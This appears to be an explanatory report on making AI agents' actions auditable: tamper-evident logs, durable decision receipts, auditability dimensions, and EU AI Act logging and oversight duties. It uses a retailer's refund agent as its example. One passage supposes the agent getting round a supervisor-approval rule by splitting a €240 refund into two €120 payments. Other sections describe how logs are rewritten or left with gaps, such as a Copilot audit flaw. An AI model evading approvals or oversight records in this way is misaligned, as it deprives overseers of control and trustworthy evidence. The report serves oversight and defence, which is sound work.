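Release evidence therefore documents people's decisions much better than it predicts the system's behaviour. If a consumer-protection authority asks the retailer why its agent refused a claim from a woman who was in hospital when the 30 days ran out, the release record can show who approved the rule, what reason they gave and whether any test case involved a customer in her position. If none did, the authority can ask why. But the retailer will have evidence of what the agent did with her claim only if it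 also recorded that decision when the agent made it.

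## How can a log prove what happened?

To show an authority how the refund agent handled one customer's claim, the retailer needs a record it made at the time and could not have secretly changed since. Ordinary logs rarely meet the second condition, because engineers keep them to fix software and an administrator can often edit them.

### Logs for debugging and records for disputes

Developers read a debugging log while something is broken. It contains whatever the programmers thought might be useful, and a missing line is usually just a nuisance. The reader of an audit record, by contrast, was not there when the events happened, may be looking years later, and may suspect the company of hiding something.

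Tallam turns this difference into a principle called "Audit as Evidence", which sets four requirements. All records must follow the same structure, every decision must produce a record, and any later alteration must be detectable. An auditor with only some of the records must also be able to establish bounds on what the system did. An ordinary log with a compliance label attached does not meet these requirements.

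The last requirement is the least familiar. Suppose an auditor has the refund agent's records 1 to 50, except number 41. The neighbouring records refer to it, so she knows it is missing. She can't tell what the agent did in that step, but she knows what it was allowed to do. For example, a payment above €200 would have needed an approval, which has its own record. Tallam tested this kind of reconstruction on 1,000 synthetic workflows, and the calculated limits always included everything the workflow had done.

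Detecting alterations takes the most machinery. A tamper-evident log lets people detect later changes to its entries, although it can't prevent them.

### Three refund records in a chain

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain. For each new record, the software joins the previous hash to the record and computes a hash of the two together:

h(n) = H(h(n−1) ‖ record n)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output. The sign ‖ means joining end to end, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. Each hash therefore depends on its own record and every record before it.

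Suppose an engineer mistakenly types the refund limit as 20 days instead of 30, and the agent refuses a valid claim for a mixer delivered 24 days ago. Before the audit, a manager changes the 24 in the log to 34 so that the refusal looks correct. The hashes in the table are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| n | Record | Stored hash | Hash recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
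| 1 | €35 kettle, delivered 9 days ago, ALLOW | 4f1a | 4f1a |
| 2 | €80 mixer, delivered ~~24~~ 34 days ago, BLOCK | 9c27 | d803 |
| 3 | €240 coffee machine, delivered 12 days ago, HOLD | 61be | 2e95 |

An auditor who recalculates the chain finds that record 2 no longer matches its stored hash. If the manager replaces 9c27 with d803, the mismatch moves to record 3, because the software computed 61be from the old value. Deleting the mixer's record would also break the chain at record 3.

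But the manager can also replace 61be with 2e95. The three records then form a valid chain, because the formula contains no secret. Rewriting a whole day's log is hardly more difficult. In *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, Beshane (2026) reports that an Apple M4 Pro computer took 97 milliseconds to do a similar job, hashing 100,000 records into a tree and signing the result. A chain alone therefore stops only people who are careless or can't access the whole log.

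### Keeping part of the proof elsewhere

A digital signature adds the missing secret, a private key. Software uses the private key to sign a record, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. In Tallam's design, the component that makes each decision also signs the record, so a database administrator without its key can't forge a replacement. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method that needs little computation and protects the entries a machine wrote before an attacker captured it. The attacker can't read those entries, and can't change or destroy them without being detected.

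These methods protect against a thief or a rogue administrator, but they do little if the retailer itself wants to change the record, since it controls both the log and the key.

In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) start from that worse case and treat the log's operator as untrusted. After each new event, the operator has to publish a signed hash computed from the entire log up to that point. If an auditor had received 61be on the day of the refusal, a chain ending in 2e95 would expose the manager's change, even if he had recalculated the whole chain correctly. Depositing a hash with an outsider is called anchoring.

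If the retailer sends the latest hash to its auditor once a day, at midnight, it can still rewrite anything that has happened since the previous midnight. If it sends one every hour, it can rewrite only about 4,200 actions. A SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes, so there is no good reason to wait a day.

Checking a single record in a chain is laborious, however. Crosby and Wallach calculate that an operator might have to send 800 MB of data to prove that one event belongs to a log of 80 million, which is as many actions as the refund agent takes in 800 days. Their prototype needed 3 KB, because it arranged the hashes in a Merkle tree. For four records, the tree looks like this:

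```
                 head = H(e ‖ f)

      e = H(a ‖ b)              f = H(c ‖ d)

a = H(record 1)           c = H(record 3)
b = H(record 2)           d = H(record 4)
```

To prove that record 2 is in the log, the retailer gives the auditor that record and the hashes a and f. She computes b, then e, then the head, and compares the result with the head she received earlier. For a day's 100,000 records she would need 17 hashes, or 544 bytes, and she would not see any other customer's data.

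A similar proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's records, unchanged and in the same order. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures*, which explains the open-source log software Trillian, calls this a consistency proof. It also warns that outsiders must keep copies of old heads, because otherwise the operator could recalculate the whole tree undetected.

The best-known use of these ideas is Certificate Transparency, a standard for public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Nordberg (2014), in *Auditable logs?*, notes that it uses Merkle trees as Crosby and Wallach describe. The owner of a web address can search the logs for certificates obtained fraudulently in their name.

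Refund logs have no such inspectors. The retailer can publish the heads but not the records, and few customers would check a hash to protect an €80 claim, so the retailer has to appoint an auditor. Crosby and Wallach insist that tampering goes undetected if nobody examines the log, and their design assumes at least one auditor who can't be corrupted. Auditors also have to compare the heads they receive, because a dishonest operator could keep two logs, each consistent, and give one to the auditor and the other to the authority.

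### When a crash erases the evidence

A log can't prove what happened if the record never reached it. Computers usually write data to fast temporary memory first and to permanent storage a little later. If a platform releases a refund and saves the record in the background, a power cut after the refund but before the save leaves a payment without evidence. Beshane argues that better queues or cryptography can't remove this gap. The operator can either make the action wait until its record is in permanent storage or accept that a crash may erase some records.

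Beshane's prototype, RuntimeGuard-AI, shows that choice in its decision receipts. A decision receipt is a durable record of one runtime decision, stating the action, the rule applied and the outcome. The prototype splits this into a record kept in the operator's log and a signed confirmation for whoever made the request. The confirmation contains a hash of the request, the record's number in the log and a field called "durable". In buffered mode, the software replies without waiting for permanent storage and sets the field to false. In the two synchronised modes, it replies only after the operating system reports that the data are safely stored, and sets the field to true.

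A customer or auditor who keeps the receipt can later demand the matching record and a proof that it is in the log. Beshane measured the overhead of each mode with four parallel workers and 2,048-byte prompts.

| Mode | Median delay | Decisions per second |
|---|---|---|
| Rule check without a record | 0.001 ms | about 1.7 million |
| Buffered | 0.14 ms | 27,193 |
| Data synchronisation | 16.0 ms | 240 |
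| Full synchronisation | 16.0 ms | 244 |

Adding workers doesn't help, because the software stores records one at a time to keep them in order. With eight workers, the delay doubled to about 32 milliseconds and the number of decisions per second stayed the same.

Safe storage is thus more than 100 times slower than buffering, but this would hardly affect the refund agent. The agent averages 1.2 actions a second, about a two-hundredth of what the slow modes can handle, and customers would not notice an extra 16 milliseconds. The retailer should therefore wait until the log entry is safely stored before paying a refund. This would be too slow for a bank that handles thousands of payments a second on one such log.

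After a crash, the prototype discards a half-written final record, but it will not start if a complete record is damaged or a record number is missing. Opening, checking and sorting 100,000 records, a full day of records for the refund agent, took 0.96 seconds. If the agent repeats a request because the reply never arrived, the prototype returns the original decision without adding a second record. If storage fails, the prototype stops making decisions, since continuing would leave a gap in the log.

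These tests used one computer and one simple text-matching rule, so they can't show how the design would perform across a company's network. The guarantee also depends on the disk having stored the data when it reports success, and a log kept on a single disk is lost if that disk is lost. Another reason for caution is that Beshane's earlier paper on RuntimeGuard-AI claimed performance that the released prototype did not reproduce. The new version is simpler, and its results are tied to hashed source code and raw data, which makes them much easier to check.

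### Was the refund paid?

A durable receipt can prove that the rule engine allowed a refund, but the customer wants to know whether she will get her money. Abak (2026), in *AIREP*, proposes separate records for four events that companies often combine into one. For the coffee machine, they would be:

- Decision: the engine allows the €240 refund.
- Control: the platform sends the instruction, or the payment system receives it.
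- Execution: the payment system reports that it made the payment.
- Effect: somebody observes that €240 has left the retailer's account.

None of these events guarantees the next. If the retailer has only the first record, it may tell the customer it has paid her even though the transfer failed. Under AIREP, checking software reports a missing record as missing, without assuming the step succeeded or failed. It also compares a hash of the authorised action with a hash of the executed one, so it would detect a mismatch if the platform authorised €240 but the payment system sent €420.

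AIREP is still experimental. Outside developers have built software that writes its records and software that checks them, but these were written for different versions of the protocol, so nobody has yet shown that independent products work together.

*Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) focuses on the order of events. In its design, only one component can make payments, and it must obtain a sealed record before making each one. A crash may therefore leave a record of a payment that never happened, but not a payment without a record. A record without a payment is the better failure because a bank statement can show whether the payment was made.

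The prototype added about 2.7 milliseconds per run. The researchers ran 10,000 trials of each attack, in which they altered records or bypassed the approval step. The prototype rejected all of these traces and no genuine ones. Rhodes and Kang acknowledge that these rejections follow directly from the design, and the tests didn't include stolen signing keys. The guarantee also fails if anyone else obtains the payment credentials, for example through an old service account that nobody closed.

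### Hardware attestation

A signature shows which key signed a record, but the auditor also needs to know which program was using the key. Beshane's design does not protect against an administrator who replaces the program, the keys and the log together. It also does not detect an administrator who restores yesterday's backup, in which every hash is valid but today's records are missing.

Bodea and colleagues built Omega to isolate agents from the software that enforces their rules. It tackles both problems with special hardware, running the agents and the log in a protected virtual machine whose memory the cloud company can't read. At startup, the hardware computes hashes of the software and includes them in a signed report, a process called attestation. An auditor can compare these hashes with those of the version she has reviewed. Every entry in Omega's protected storage also receives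 a number from a counter that only goes up, so a restored backup is recognizable by its old numbers.

Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds. Omega can reuse most of these results, so attesting the input and output of each request adds about 0.2 seconds, which would be acceptable for refunds.

Attestation identifies the program that wrote the log but, like a signed build statement, doesn't show that the program's rules are right. Omega doesn't defend against physical attacks on the machine or against side channels, such as timing differences that leak secrets. The prototype also lacked the hardware separation between agents and the log software, so the researchers had to estimate how much overhead it would add. If the refund agent uses a model hosted by a provider such as OpenAI, the retailer's own hardware can't attest what runs on the provider's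 computers.

### Unaltered is not the same as true

Someone who holds a valid key can sign a false report. As Abak states, "Evidence is not truth". Honest mistakes are probably more common. If a courier scanned a parcel as delivered ten days before it arrived, the order database contains the wrong date, the engine refuses a valid claim, and the log preserves the error. The auditor can discover the error only from another source, such as the customer's delivery photograph.

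The reason for a decision is also hard to establish. If a fixed rule made the decision, an auditor can rerun the recorded request, provided the retailer kept the old rule and the data it used. AIREP doesn't ensure this, because it requires a record to name the basis for a decision but not to preserve an exact copy of the policy. If a language model made the decision, the log can preserve the prompt and any explanation the model wrote. That proves the model wrote the explanation, but not that it describes what caused the refusal.

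A complete and accurate explanation may still reveal a bad policy. Rhodes and Kang note that a harmful action passes all their checks if the rules permit it. For example, the customer who was in hospital could receive proof that the agent applied the 30-day limit correctly.

### The gap in Copilot's audit log

Completeness is the easiest of these properties to take for granted. In July 2025 Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio found that Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with a company's files, sometimes summarised a file without the audit log recording which file it had used. A user could cause this deliberately by wording a request in a certain way, but according to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, it could also happen by chance. An employee leaving for a competitor could have read confidential files through Copilot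 without the log showing it.

Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and scheduled a full fix for 17 August. On 14 August it told Korman that it had no plans to inform customers. heise online's *AI assistant* reports that another researcher had already presented the problem at a security conference in August 2024. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes an independent test, run after the fix, in which the audit record did include the files.

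The software never recorded the information, so a hash chain would not have exposed the gap. The existing entries could have been genuine, unaltered and in the right order, with no entry number missing.

*Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026), from the monitoring company Datadog's Security Labs, describes a similar fault and a test the retailer could copy. The researchers created a test agent in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, changed its settings, waited a day and compared the log with Microsoft's list of events it should contain. Four kinds of event were missing, including removing an agent's login requirement and turning off its conversation log. Microsoft fixed all four by October 2025, but in later tests the log again missed two of them some of the time. In March 2026 Microsoft said its engineers could not reproduce the problem. Because a log can pass one test and fail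 a later one, the retailer should repeat its own test after every update.

The retailer can also compare the log with records from other systems every day. The bank statement will show refunds missing from the log. It won't show missing refusals, because no money moves when the agent refuses a claim. To find those, the retailer could match the messages in its customer-service inbox with the decisions in the log.

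### Personal data in the log

After such failures, a company may be tempted to record everything, and it could afford the storage. Rhodes and Kang's compressed records take up about 1.1 KB for a run of eight events, so 600,000 refund requests a month would need roughly 660 MB. Adding the messages and documents the agent reads might multiply that by 10 or 100, which is still cheap to store.

Privacy is the stronger reason for restraint. The customer who missed the deadline explained that she had been in hospital, so a full record of her claim contains information about her health. If she has the same customer number in every system, anyone with access can also link the claim to her other purchases.

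The log also records what employees do. It can show how long a supervisor looked at each refund before she approved it, and a manager could use those times to rank staff by speed. That would give her a reason to review less carefully, even though the log was supposed to show careful review. This monitoring needs no new software. Office 365 for IT Pros lists three ways for administrators to retrieve records of how staff have used Copilot. It also reports a warning from the law firm Redgrave that the other side in a lawsuit could demand files that Copilot opened only briefly while searching for an answer.

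One remedy is to redact (remove or mask) personal details. This has to happen before the record is sealed, because changing it afterwards looks the same as tampering. Tallam's design therefore lets the platform redact a field before sealing, and requires later corrections to be new records that refer to the old one. The retailer could log "medical reason given" in place of the customer's message, which would keep her diagnosis out of the log.

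The retailer can also log only a hash of the message and store the text elsewhere under stricter access rules. Beshane's prototype records hashes and selected details instead of the full prompt. But Beshane and Abak both point out that hashing does not hide information that is easy to guess. There are only 20,000 possible refund amounts up to €200, and a computer can hash them all almost instantly to see which one matches. The retailer can prevent this by adding a long random number, called a salt, to the text before hashing it. If it later deletes both the text and the salt, the hash remains in the log and the chain still works, but nobody can use the hash to test guesses.

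Deleting records after a set time is harder to combine with a chain, because each hash depends on everything before it. Tallam suggests keeping the tree heads and proofs for deleted records, or openly accepting a date before which nobody can check the log's integrity. Crosby and Wallach offer a more precise method, which attaches labels to records and combines the labels up the tree. An operator can then delete records under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted no others. The retailer could use this to delete old refund records while showing that it kept every one under dispute.

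The law partly determines how long the retailer must keep records, but any time limit removes evidence that a customer may need. Suppose the retailer deletes messages after 90 days and the woman complains after five months. The retailer can still prove when the agent refused her claim and which rule it applied, but not whether she had told the agent she was in hospital.

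## What must a record contain to settle an auditor's question?

An unaltered log can still lack the information an auditor needs. Suppose the retailer has a sealed record of the €240 coffee machine refund, with the order number, amount, delivery date and time of payment. The retailer requires a supervisor to approve refunds above €200. If the record has no field for approvals, the auditor can't use it to check whether a supervisor approved this one.

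### Accountability, auditability and auditing

*Auditable Agents*, an April 2026 position paper by Nian and colleagues, tries to define what an agent's records must contain. It first separates three terms that people often use interchangeably. In the paper's terms, accountability is the aim, and it is achieved when an auditor can judge whether the agent kept to its rules and who is responsible if it didn't. Auditability supplies the evidence for that judgment, and auditing means using the evidence to reach a verdict. The retailer could therefore have an auditable agent that nobody audits, or hire an auditor who finds no usable evidence.

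This sense of accountability is narrower than Bovens's, which also requires a forum that can question the actor, and possible consequences. The paper's main claim, that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, follows almost automatically from its own definitions. Under Bovens's definition, the claim is too strong, because a consumer-protection authority can question a retailer that kept no records and penalise it for keeping none. But without records, the authority would struggle to work out which customers the agent had wrongly refused.

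### The five parts of a verdict

Nian and colleagues derive their five dimensions of evidence from the verdict an auditor should be able to give. A full verdict covers the action, its context, whether the action complied, who was responsible and what protects the record. Each part depends on a different quality of the evidence.

| Dimension | Auditor's question | Evidence for the coffee machine refund |
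|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The payment, its amount and its result |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The hold, the approval and any earlier attempts |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | Every field that the refund rule uses |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The chain from the payment back to the original request |
| Evidence integrity | Is the record trustworthy? | Hashes and signatures |

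The paper measures most dimensions in two ways, because a log can score well on one and badly on the other. For actions, it measures the share that the log records and the share of necessary fields kept for each recorded action. Suppose an auditor needs five fields for a refund: the tool, the time, the order, the amount and the result. A log that records every refund but keeps only the tool and the time scores 100% on the first measure and 40% on the second.

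An auditor may need to see earlier attempts to judge a permitted action, because it can follow a forbidden one. Suppose the platform holds the €240 refund for approval and the agent then pays €120 twice on the same order. The retailer's rule allows both payments, because each is below €200 and together they don't exceed the price. Unless the log includes the held request, the auditor sees two ordinary refunds and can't tell that the agent got round the approval rule.

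Responsibility often runs through several systems. If the retailer adds a chat agent that passes requests to the refund agent, the chain leads from the payment tool through the two agents to the customer. The paper's main measure counts only complete chains, so a log that always omits the last link scores zero. The measure is strict but sensible, since the missing link may be the important one.

Even a complete chain can lead to the wrong person, because it shows where the request came from, not who wrote the rule. The agent refused the claim for the mixer because an engineer had typed 20 days instead of 30, but the chain would lead back to the customer who asked for the refund. To find the engineer, the auditor would need the version of the rule and the record of who changed it.

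The paper scores integrity from 0 to 3, with 0 for no protection, 1 for a log that only accepts additions, 2 for a hash chain, and 3 for digital signatures. Any signed log scores 3, even if the operator holds the key, and depositing hashes with an outsider adds no extra point.

A system counts as auditable under this scheme if it reaches a threshold on each of the main measures. The company sets the thresholds, and Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no tested method for choosing them. Two companies could therefore both call their agents auditable while keeping very different logs.

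### When one missing field makes a rule undecidable

The most useful part of the framework is that an auditor who tests a record against a machine-checkable rule can get the result "undecidable", as well as "comply" or "violate". "Undecidable" means that the record lacks something the rule depends on, so reading it more carefully won't help.

Nian and colleagues state this as a proposition. Take all the fields that a rule requires, and all the records that could help decide it. If even one required field appears in none of those records, the rule is undecidable. For the coffee machine:

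```
rule requires:   order, amount, approval
log contains:    order, amount, delivery date, time of payment
missing:         approval
result:          UNDECIDABLE
```

The proof takes only a few lines because the paper defines a decidable rule as one whose required fields are all available. The result still matters in practice because the log's format is usually the same for every refund. Omitting one field therefore affects a whole class of cases, and recording millions more events in the same format doesn't help. Without the approval field, nobody could check the approval rule for any refund above €200, and those made up a quarter of the retailer's refunds in January.

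The proposition is slightly too strict for conditional rules. A €35 refund needs no approval, so the amount alone shows that it complied with the approval rule. But read literally, the paper's definition would make the rule undecidable for that refund because the approval field is missing. The retailer can avoid this by listing the required fields separately for refunds above and below €200.

An approval field can also be present but empty. This could mean that no supervisor approved the refund, which would be a violation, or that a supervisor approved it in an email that never reached the log. Nian and colleagues describe a similar problem with whole phases of an agent's work, and suggest explicitly marking when each phase begins and ends. The retailer's platform could log "approval requested", followed by "approved", "refused" or "expired". A payment after "expired" would then be a clear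 violation.

The auditor also has to know which rule applied. Management lowered the approval threshold to €150, so whether an unapproved refund of €180 was compliant depends on whether it was issued before the new rule took effect. Even an otherwise complete record of the refund can't settle this unless it identifies the version of the rule in force.

All of this works only for rules that software can check. Nian and colleagues leave open whether records could ever settle other kinds of question, such as whether an agent disclosed information that might identify a customer. The retailer's duty to treat customers fairly raises the same difficulty. A good record would give an auditor the evidence she needs, but she would still have to judge whether the retailer had been fair.

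### What 617 security findings say about logs

To find out how common such gaps are, Nian and colleagues used a scan of six open-source agent projects, including the programming agents OpenHands and SWE-agent. The program, Agent Audit, examined the projects' code without running it and reported 617 security findings, of which it rated 269 critical and placed 134 in its highest confidence tier. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the language model without checking it.

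The researchers use these findings as a proxy for poor auditability. They argue that a system with unchecked tool inputs can't produce trustworthy records of its actions, and that projects which neglect basic security are unlikely to meet the harder demands of an audit. The second argument is plausible, but the first goes too far, because a program can run a dangerous command and still record it accurately. A secure program may also keep no record at all.

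The count of 617 findings is also uncertain. When the group ran a later version of the scanner on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, the scanner produced 680 findings and automatically classified 615 of them as probable false positives. Most of those concerned privileges that OpenClaw deliberately gives its extensions. The false-positive rate may differ for the six projects, but their 617 findings can't all be counted as confirmed faults. It would have been more informative to check how many of the six projects record approvals, retries and the version of the rule.

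The paper compares 11 earlier systems and frameworks. In the researchers' assessment, none covered all five dimensions, and integrity and context were the most neglected. Even Aegis, the group's own system for blocking tool calls, records the immediate caller better than the full chain of delegation. The group has not yet completed an audit of a deployed system, so nobody has shown that the five dimensions lead to sound verdicts in practice.

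### Working out who wrote a text without logs

Sometimes the only evidence left is the text an agent produced. Suppose several agents helped write a letter refusing a customer's claim, and the retailer has since deleted its log, but the customer still has the letter. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026), a paper from the same group, describes a way to work out which agent wrote which part.

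The method has to be in place before the text is written. Each agent has a secret key that slightly changes the probabilities of the words its model chooses. The changes are too small for a reader to notice, but they leave a statistical pattern. An auditor with a register of the keys tests which key best fits each stretch of text and looks for the points where the best fit changes.

In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. In a separate test of damaged evidence, with all agent identifiers removed, its agent-level accuracy was only about 21% to 24%, compared with 0% to 4% for other methods. The researchers have not tested the method against someone who deliberately tries to erase the pattern.

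If the retailer rents its model, it would probably also need the provider's help, because the pattern has to be added while the model is choosing its words. The result would identify the agent that wrote "we cannot accept your claim", but not which rule it applied or whether a supervisor saw the case. Nian and colleagues accept that such recovery can't check compliance or repair a damaged record, and they don't offer it as a substitute for logging.

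### Checks that accept any trace as evidence

A company can also wrongly assume that its logs are good enough. For example, a governance platform might show a green tick for "audit evidence" whenever a trace exists. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) tested how often such simple checks go wrong.

The benchmark has 64 synthetic cases, which combine eight kinds of record with eight conditions. The records include provenance graphs, signed delegation tokens and logs from tool firewalls. In one condition the record is complete, and in the other seven software damages it, for example by removing the applicable policy, breaking the chain of delegation or keeping only the final action. The questions concern eight properties of a decision, such as who acted, on whose authority, under which policy and with which version of the system.

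A check overclaims when it marks as sufficient a record that lacks something the question requires. Only the eight complete cases are sufficient.

| Check | Cases it called sufficient | Overclaims |
|---|---|---|
| A trace exists | 56 of 64 | 48 (75%) |
| The record follows a valid schema | 56 of 64 | 48 (75%) |
| A ledger entry exists | 40 of 64 | 32 (50%) |
| Four standard kinds of document are present | 8 of 64 | 0 |
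| The record passes a validator for its own format | 8 of 64 | 0 |
| Solozobov's own scorer | 8 of 64 | 0 |

The ledger result is a useful warning because that check looks for signed or hash-chained entries, which protect what the company recorded but can't supply a policy it left out.

The percentages mean little outside the benchmark. Since 56 of the 64 cases are insufficient by design, a check that always answered "sufficient" would overclaim on 87.5% of them. Each simple check also gave the same answer for all eight kinds of record in a given condition, so the 64 cases provide little more information than eight would. If half the cases had been complete, the trace check would have overclaimed on about 43%. How often the trace check would mislead a real company depends on how often that company's records are damaged or incomplete, which synthetic cases can't show.

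Solozobov's scorer and two of the simpler checks never overclaimed, and all three picked out the same eight cases. The scorer's advantage is that it is also meant to identify which properties are missing. It was right in 56.25% of those judgements, which is not much better than a coin toss, since each property is classed as either sufficient or insufficient. It was right only 25% of the time about what action the agent had requested, carried out or exceeded.

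Solozobov, an independent researcher, designed the benchmark, the labelling rules and the scorer alone. The labels come from fixed rules, so applying the rules twice gave the same labels. No outside auditors checked whether they would judge the records the same way. Solozobov acknowledges these limits and has published the cases and code, so others can test different checks on them. For now, the benchmark clearly demonstrates a mistake but doesn't measure how common it is.

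### Putting approvals in the same log

Model cards, datasheets and logs of training runs often omit who approved a change, under what conditions and why, according to *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026). Model cards and datasheets describe a model or dataset at one point in time, and the logs record each training run. The details of an approval may be in emails and tickets, or may not be recorded at all.

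The paper's main example is an invented bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank wants to know which version was running, which prompt it used, who had approved it and whether anyone had made an emergency change. The proposed audit trail would put the answers in one chronological, tamper-evident log. Software would record technical events, such as tests and deployments, and people would record three kinds of decision. An approval authorises something, a waiver permits a departure from the normal controls, and an attestation states that something is true, for example that the tests were complete. The record of each decision would list its owner, the reasons, the systems it covers and any limits.

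The events share identifiers, so an auditor can put them in order. Here is what the log might look like for the retailer's pre-Christmas waiver, which let the refund agent go live despite failed Portuguese test cases.

| Date | Event | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 10 December | Test | Version 41 fails some Portuguese cases |
| 10 December | Waiver | Manager permits release; staff handle Portuguese until 24 December |
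| 11 December | Deployment | Version 41 goes live |
| 28 December | Refund decision | Version 41 refuses a claim written in Portuguese |

The first three events show that the exception had expired four days before the refusal and that nobody had recorded a new one. Each entry would look unremarkable if they were kept in separate systems. Software could also check such sequences. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that high-risk systems might need a recorded approval before any deployment.

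The last row needs a different kind of record. Nian and colleagues point out that the audit trail follows a model from training to monitoring but does not record an agent's tool calls, retries and handovers in detail. The retailer would need to put the version number in every decision receipt so that an auditor can connect the receipt to the audit trail.

Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source version in Python. Engineers can attach it to common training and web software with a few lines of code, and managers can enter approvals and waivers through a separate program. This shows the idea is feasible, but the paper reports no trial in a working company. The prototype takes the name of the decision's owner from a form and links the records by hashes, without signatures. The hashes would therefore reveal a later change to the manager's name, but they wouldn't prove that the manager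 made the entry.

The researchers say the finished log would show the order of events but not that one caused another. The bank would still have to interview staff and examine the conversation to learn why the customer received bad advice.

### What the AI Act requires

European law also requires logs, but mostly for high-risk AI systems. The refund agent probably isn't one, though a similar agent that decided whether customers were creditworthy enough to pay in instalments probably would be.

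Under the central duty, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must technically allow the automatic recording of events throughout its lifetime. It must be able to log events relevant to identifying risks or substantial modifications, helping the provider monitor the system after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. The level of traceability must be "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system".

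Article 12 sets a fixed list of log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. For the instalment agent, Article 12 lists no fields. It doesn't mention approvals or a chain of responsibility, and it doesn't require protection against tampering.

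Article 19, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 19*, requires providers to keep automatically generated logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6), on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, sets the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, especially data protection law, can change the period. Both duties cover only logs under the company's own control, so if the agent's provider stores everything on its own servers, the retailer may have nothing to keep. The retailer should settle in the contract who stores which logs and how quickly it can get them.

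Six months is a short time to keep records that a dispute may depend on, because a customer who complains after seven months may find that the company has lawfully deleted them. Since the retention period must suit the system's purpose, an authority could argue that a company should keep records of an agent's credit decisions for longer.

These duties were meant to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them without changing the logging rules. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation's stated reason for the delay is that technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time.

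A high-risk system already on the market before its compliance date has to follow the rules only once its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A retailer that starts using its instalment agent in November 2027 could therefore avoid the logging duties for years, depending largely on whether replacing the underlying language model counts as a significant change.

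### Which events the draft standards want logged

Because Article 12 is so general, companies will look to technical standards for the details. If the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, products that follow it are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Two standards on logging are in preparation.

The international standard is ISO/IEC 24970. National standards bodies voted on the draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), between November 2025 and February 2026. It had apparently reached its final draft by May, since the European standard cites it as a final draft. The catalogue entry for the European version gives a publication date of 14 June 2027, less than six months before the first high-risk duties apply.

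The European standard, prEN 18229-1, ties logging more closely to the AI Act. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went to national standards bodies for comment in May 2026 and may still change. It groups the events to log by purpose:

- events that help people analyse hazardous situations and other risks to health, safety or fundamental rights;
- signs of a possible substantial modification;
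- events for monitoring the system after sale;
- events that help the deployer monitor its operation.

It also has separate requirements for remote biometric identification, which follow the Act's fixed list.

The ISO/IEC draft lists events that should trigger a log entry. Those that arise during operation include software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, and users' requests and their outcomes. Others come from human oversight or from automated monitoring, such as signs of bias, drift and inputs outside the system's intended domain. The draft tells a company to select events from the list according to risk, so it doesn't have to log them all. But the company's technical documentation must explain and justify the selection, which gives an assessor specific reasons to challenge.

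### Would a lawful log pass the five-part test?

The table compares the five dimensions with the text of Article 12 and the ISO/IEC draft.

| Auditor's question | Article 12 | ISO/IEC draft |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Events relevant to risk and monitoring | Adds specific triggers, such as requests and outcomes |
| In what context? | "Appropriate" traceability | Links between events where risk requires them and they are feasible |
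| Did it comply with policy? | Company policy not mentioned | Company must justify which events it logs |
| Who was responsible? | Named people only for remote biometric identification | Human oversight can trigger entries |
| Is the record trustworthy? | No specific protection | Company must identify its own integrity requirements |

A log could plausibly satisfy Article 12 and still fail the test. Suppose the instalment agent's log contains every application, decision, error and drift alarm, but credit officers approve large loans by email. The log would serve all three of the Act's purposes reasonably well, but an auditor couldn't use it to decide whether an officer had approved a particular loan. Article 12 doesn't explicitly require the log to include approvals, though an authority might reasonably read it that way because approvals are relevant to monitoring the system's operation.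 The ISO/IEC draft supports that reading, since some of its logging triggers come from human oversight.

A log can also satisfy all five dimensions and still fail to comply with the Act. The dimensions include no minimum storage period, so a company could keep excellent records for three months and then delete them. A log might also contain every field that the company's own rules require but nothing about drift or risks to fundamental rights. These gaps are unsurprising because the Act is mainly about whether a system is dangerous, while the five dimensions are about whether a particular action followed a rule.

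The retailer therefore has to work out for itself which fields its rules require. One way is to run 20 invented refunds before launch, some of them without the necessary approval, and give only the log to a colleague who wasn't involved. If she can't tell whether a refund complied, the log has a gap. The test won't find every gap, and the ISO/IEC draft warns that developers can't fully know what is important to log until the system is running. But the retailer should find as many as it can before launch, because a field added later helps only with later refunds, and Nian and colleagues note that no analysis can recover a field that nobody recorded and that left no other trace.

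## Can people oversee an AI system through these tools?

A complete log of the refund agent's decisions is useful only if someone reads it and can act on what they find. Companies usually give this task to employees such as the retailer's supervisor, who approves refunds above €200. This is a form of human oversight, which means that named people can understand, question, override or stop an AI system. European law will require it for high-risk systems, but in experiments people have often done it badly.

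### What the AI Act requires

Providers of high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page on the AI Act. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
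- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system, for example with a stop button.

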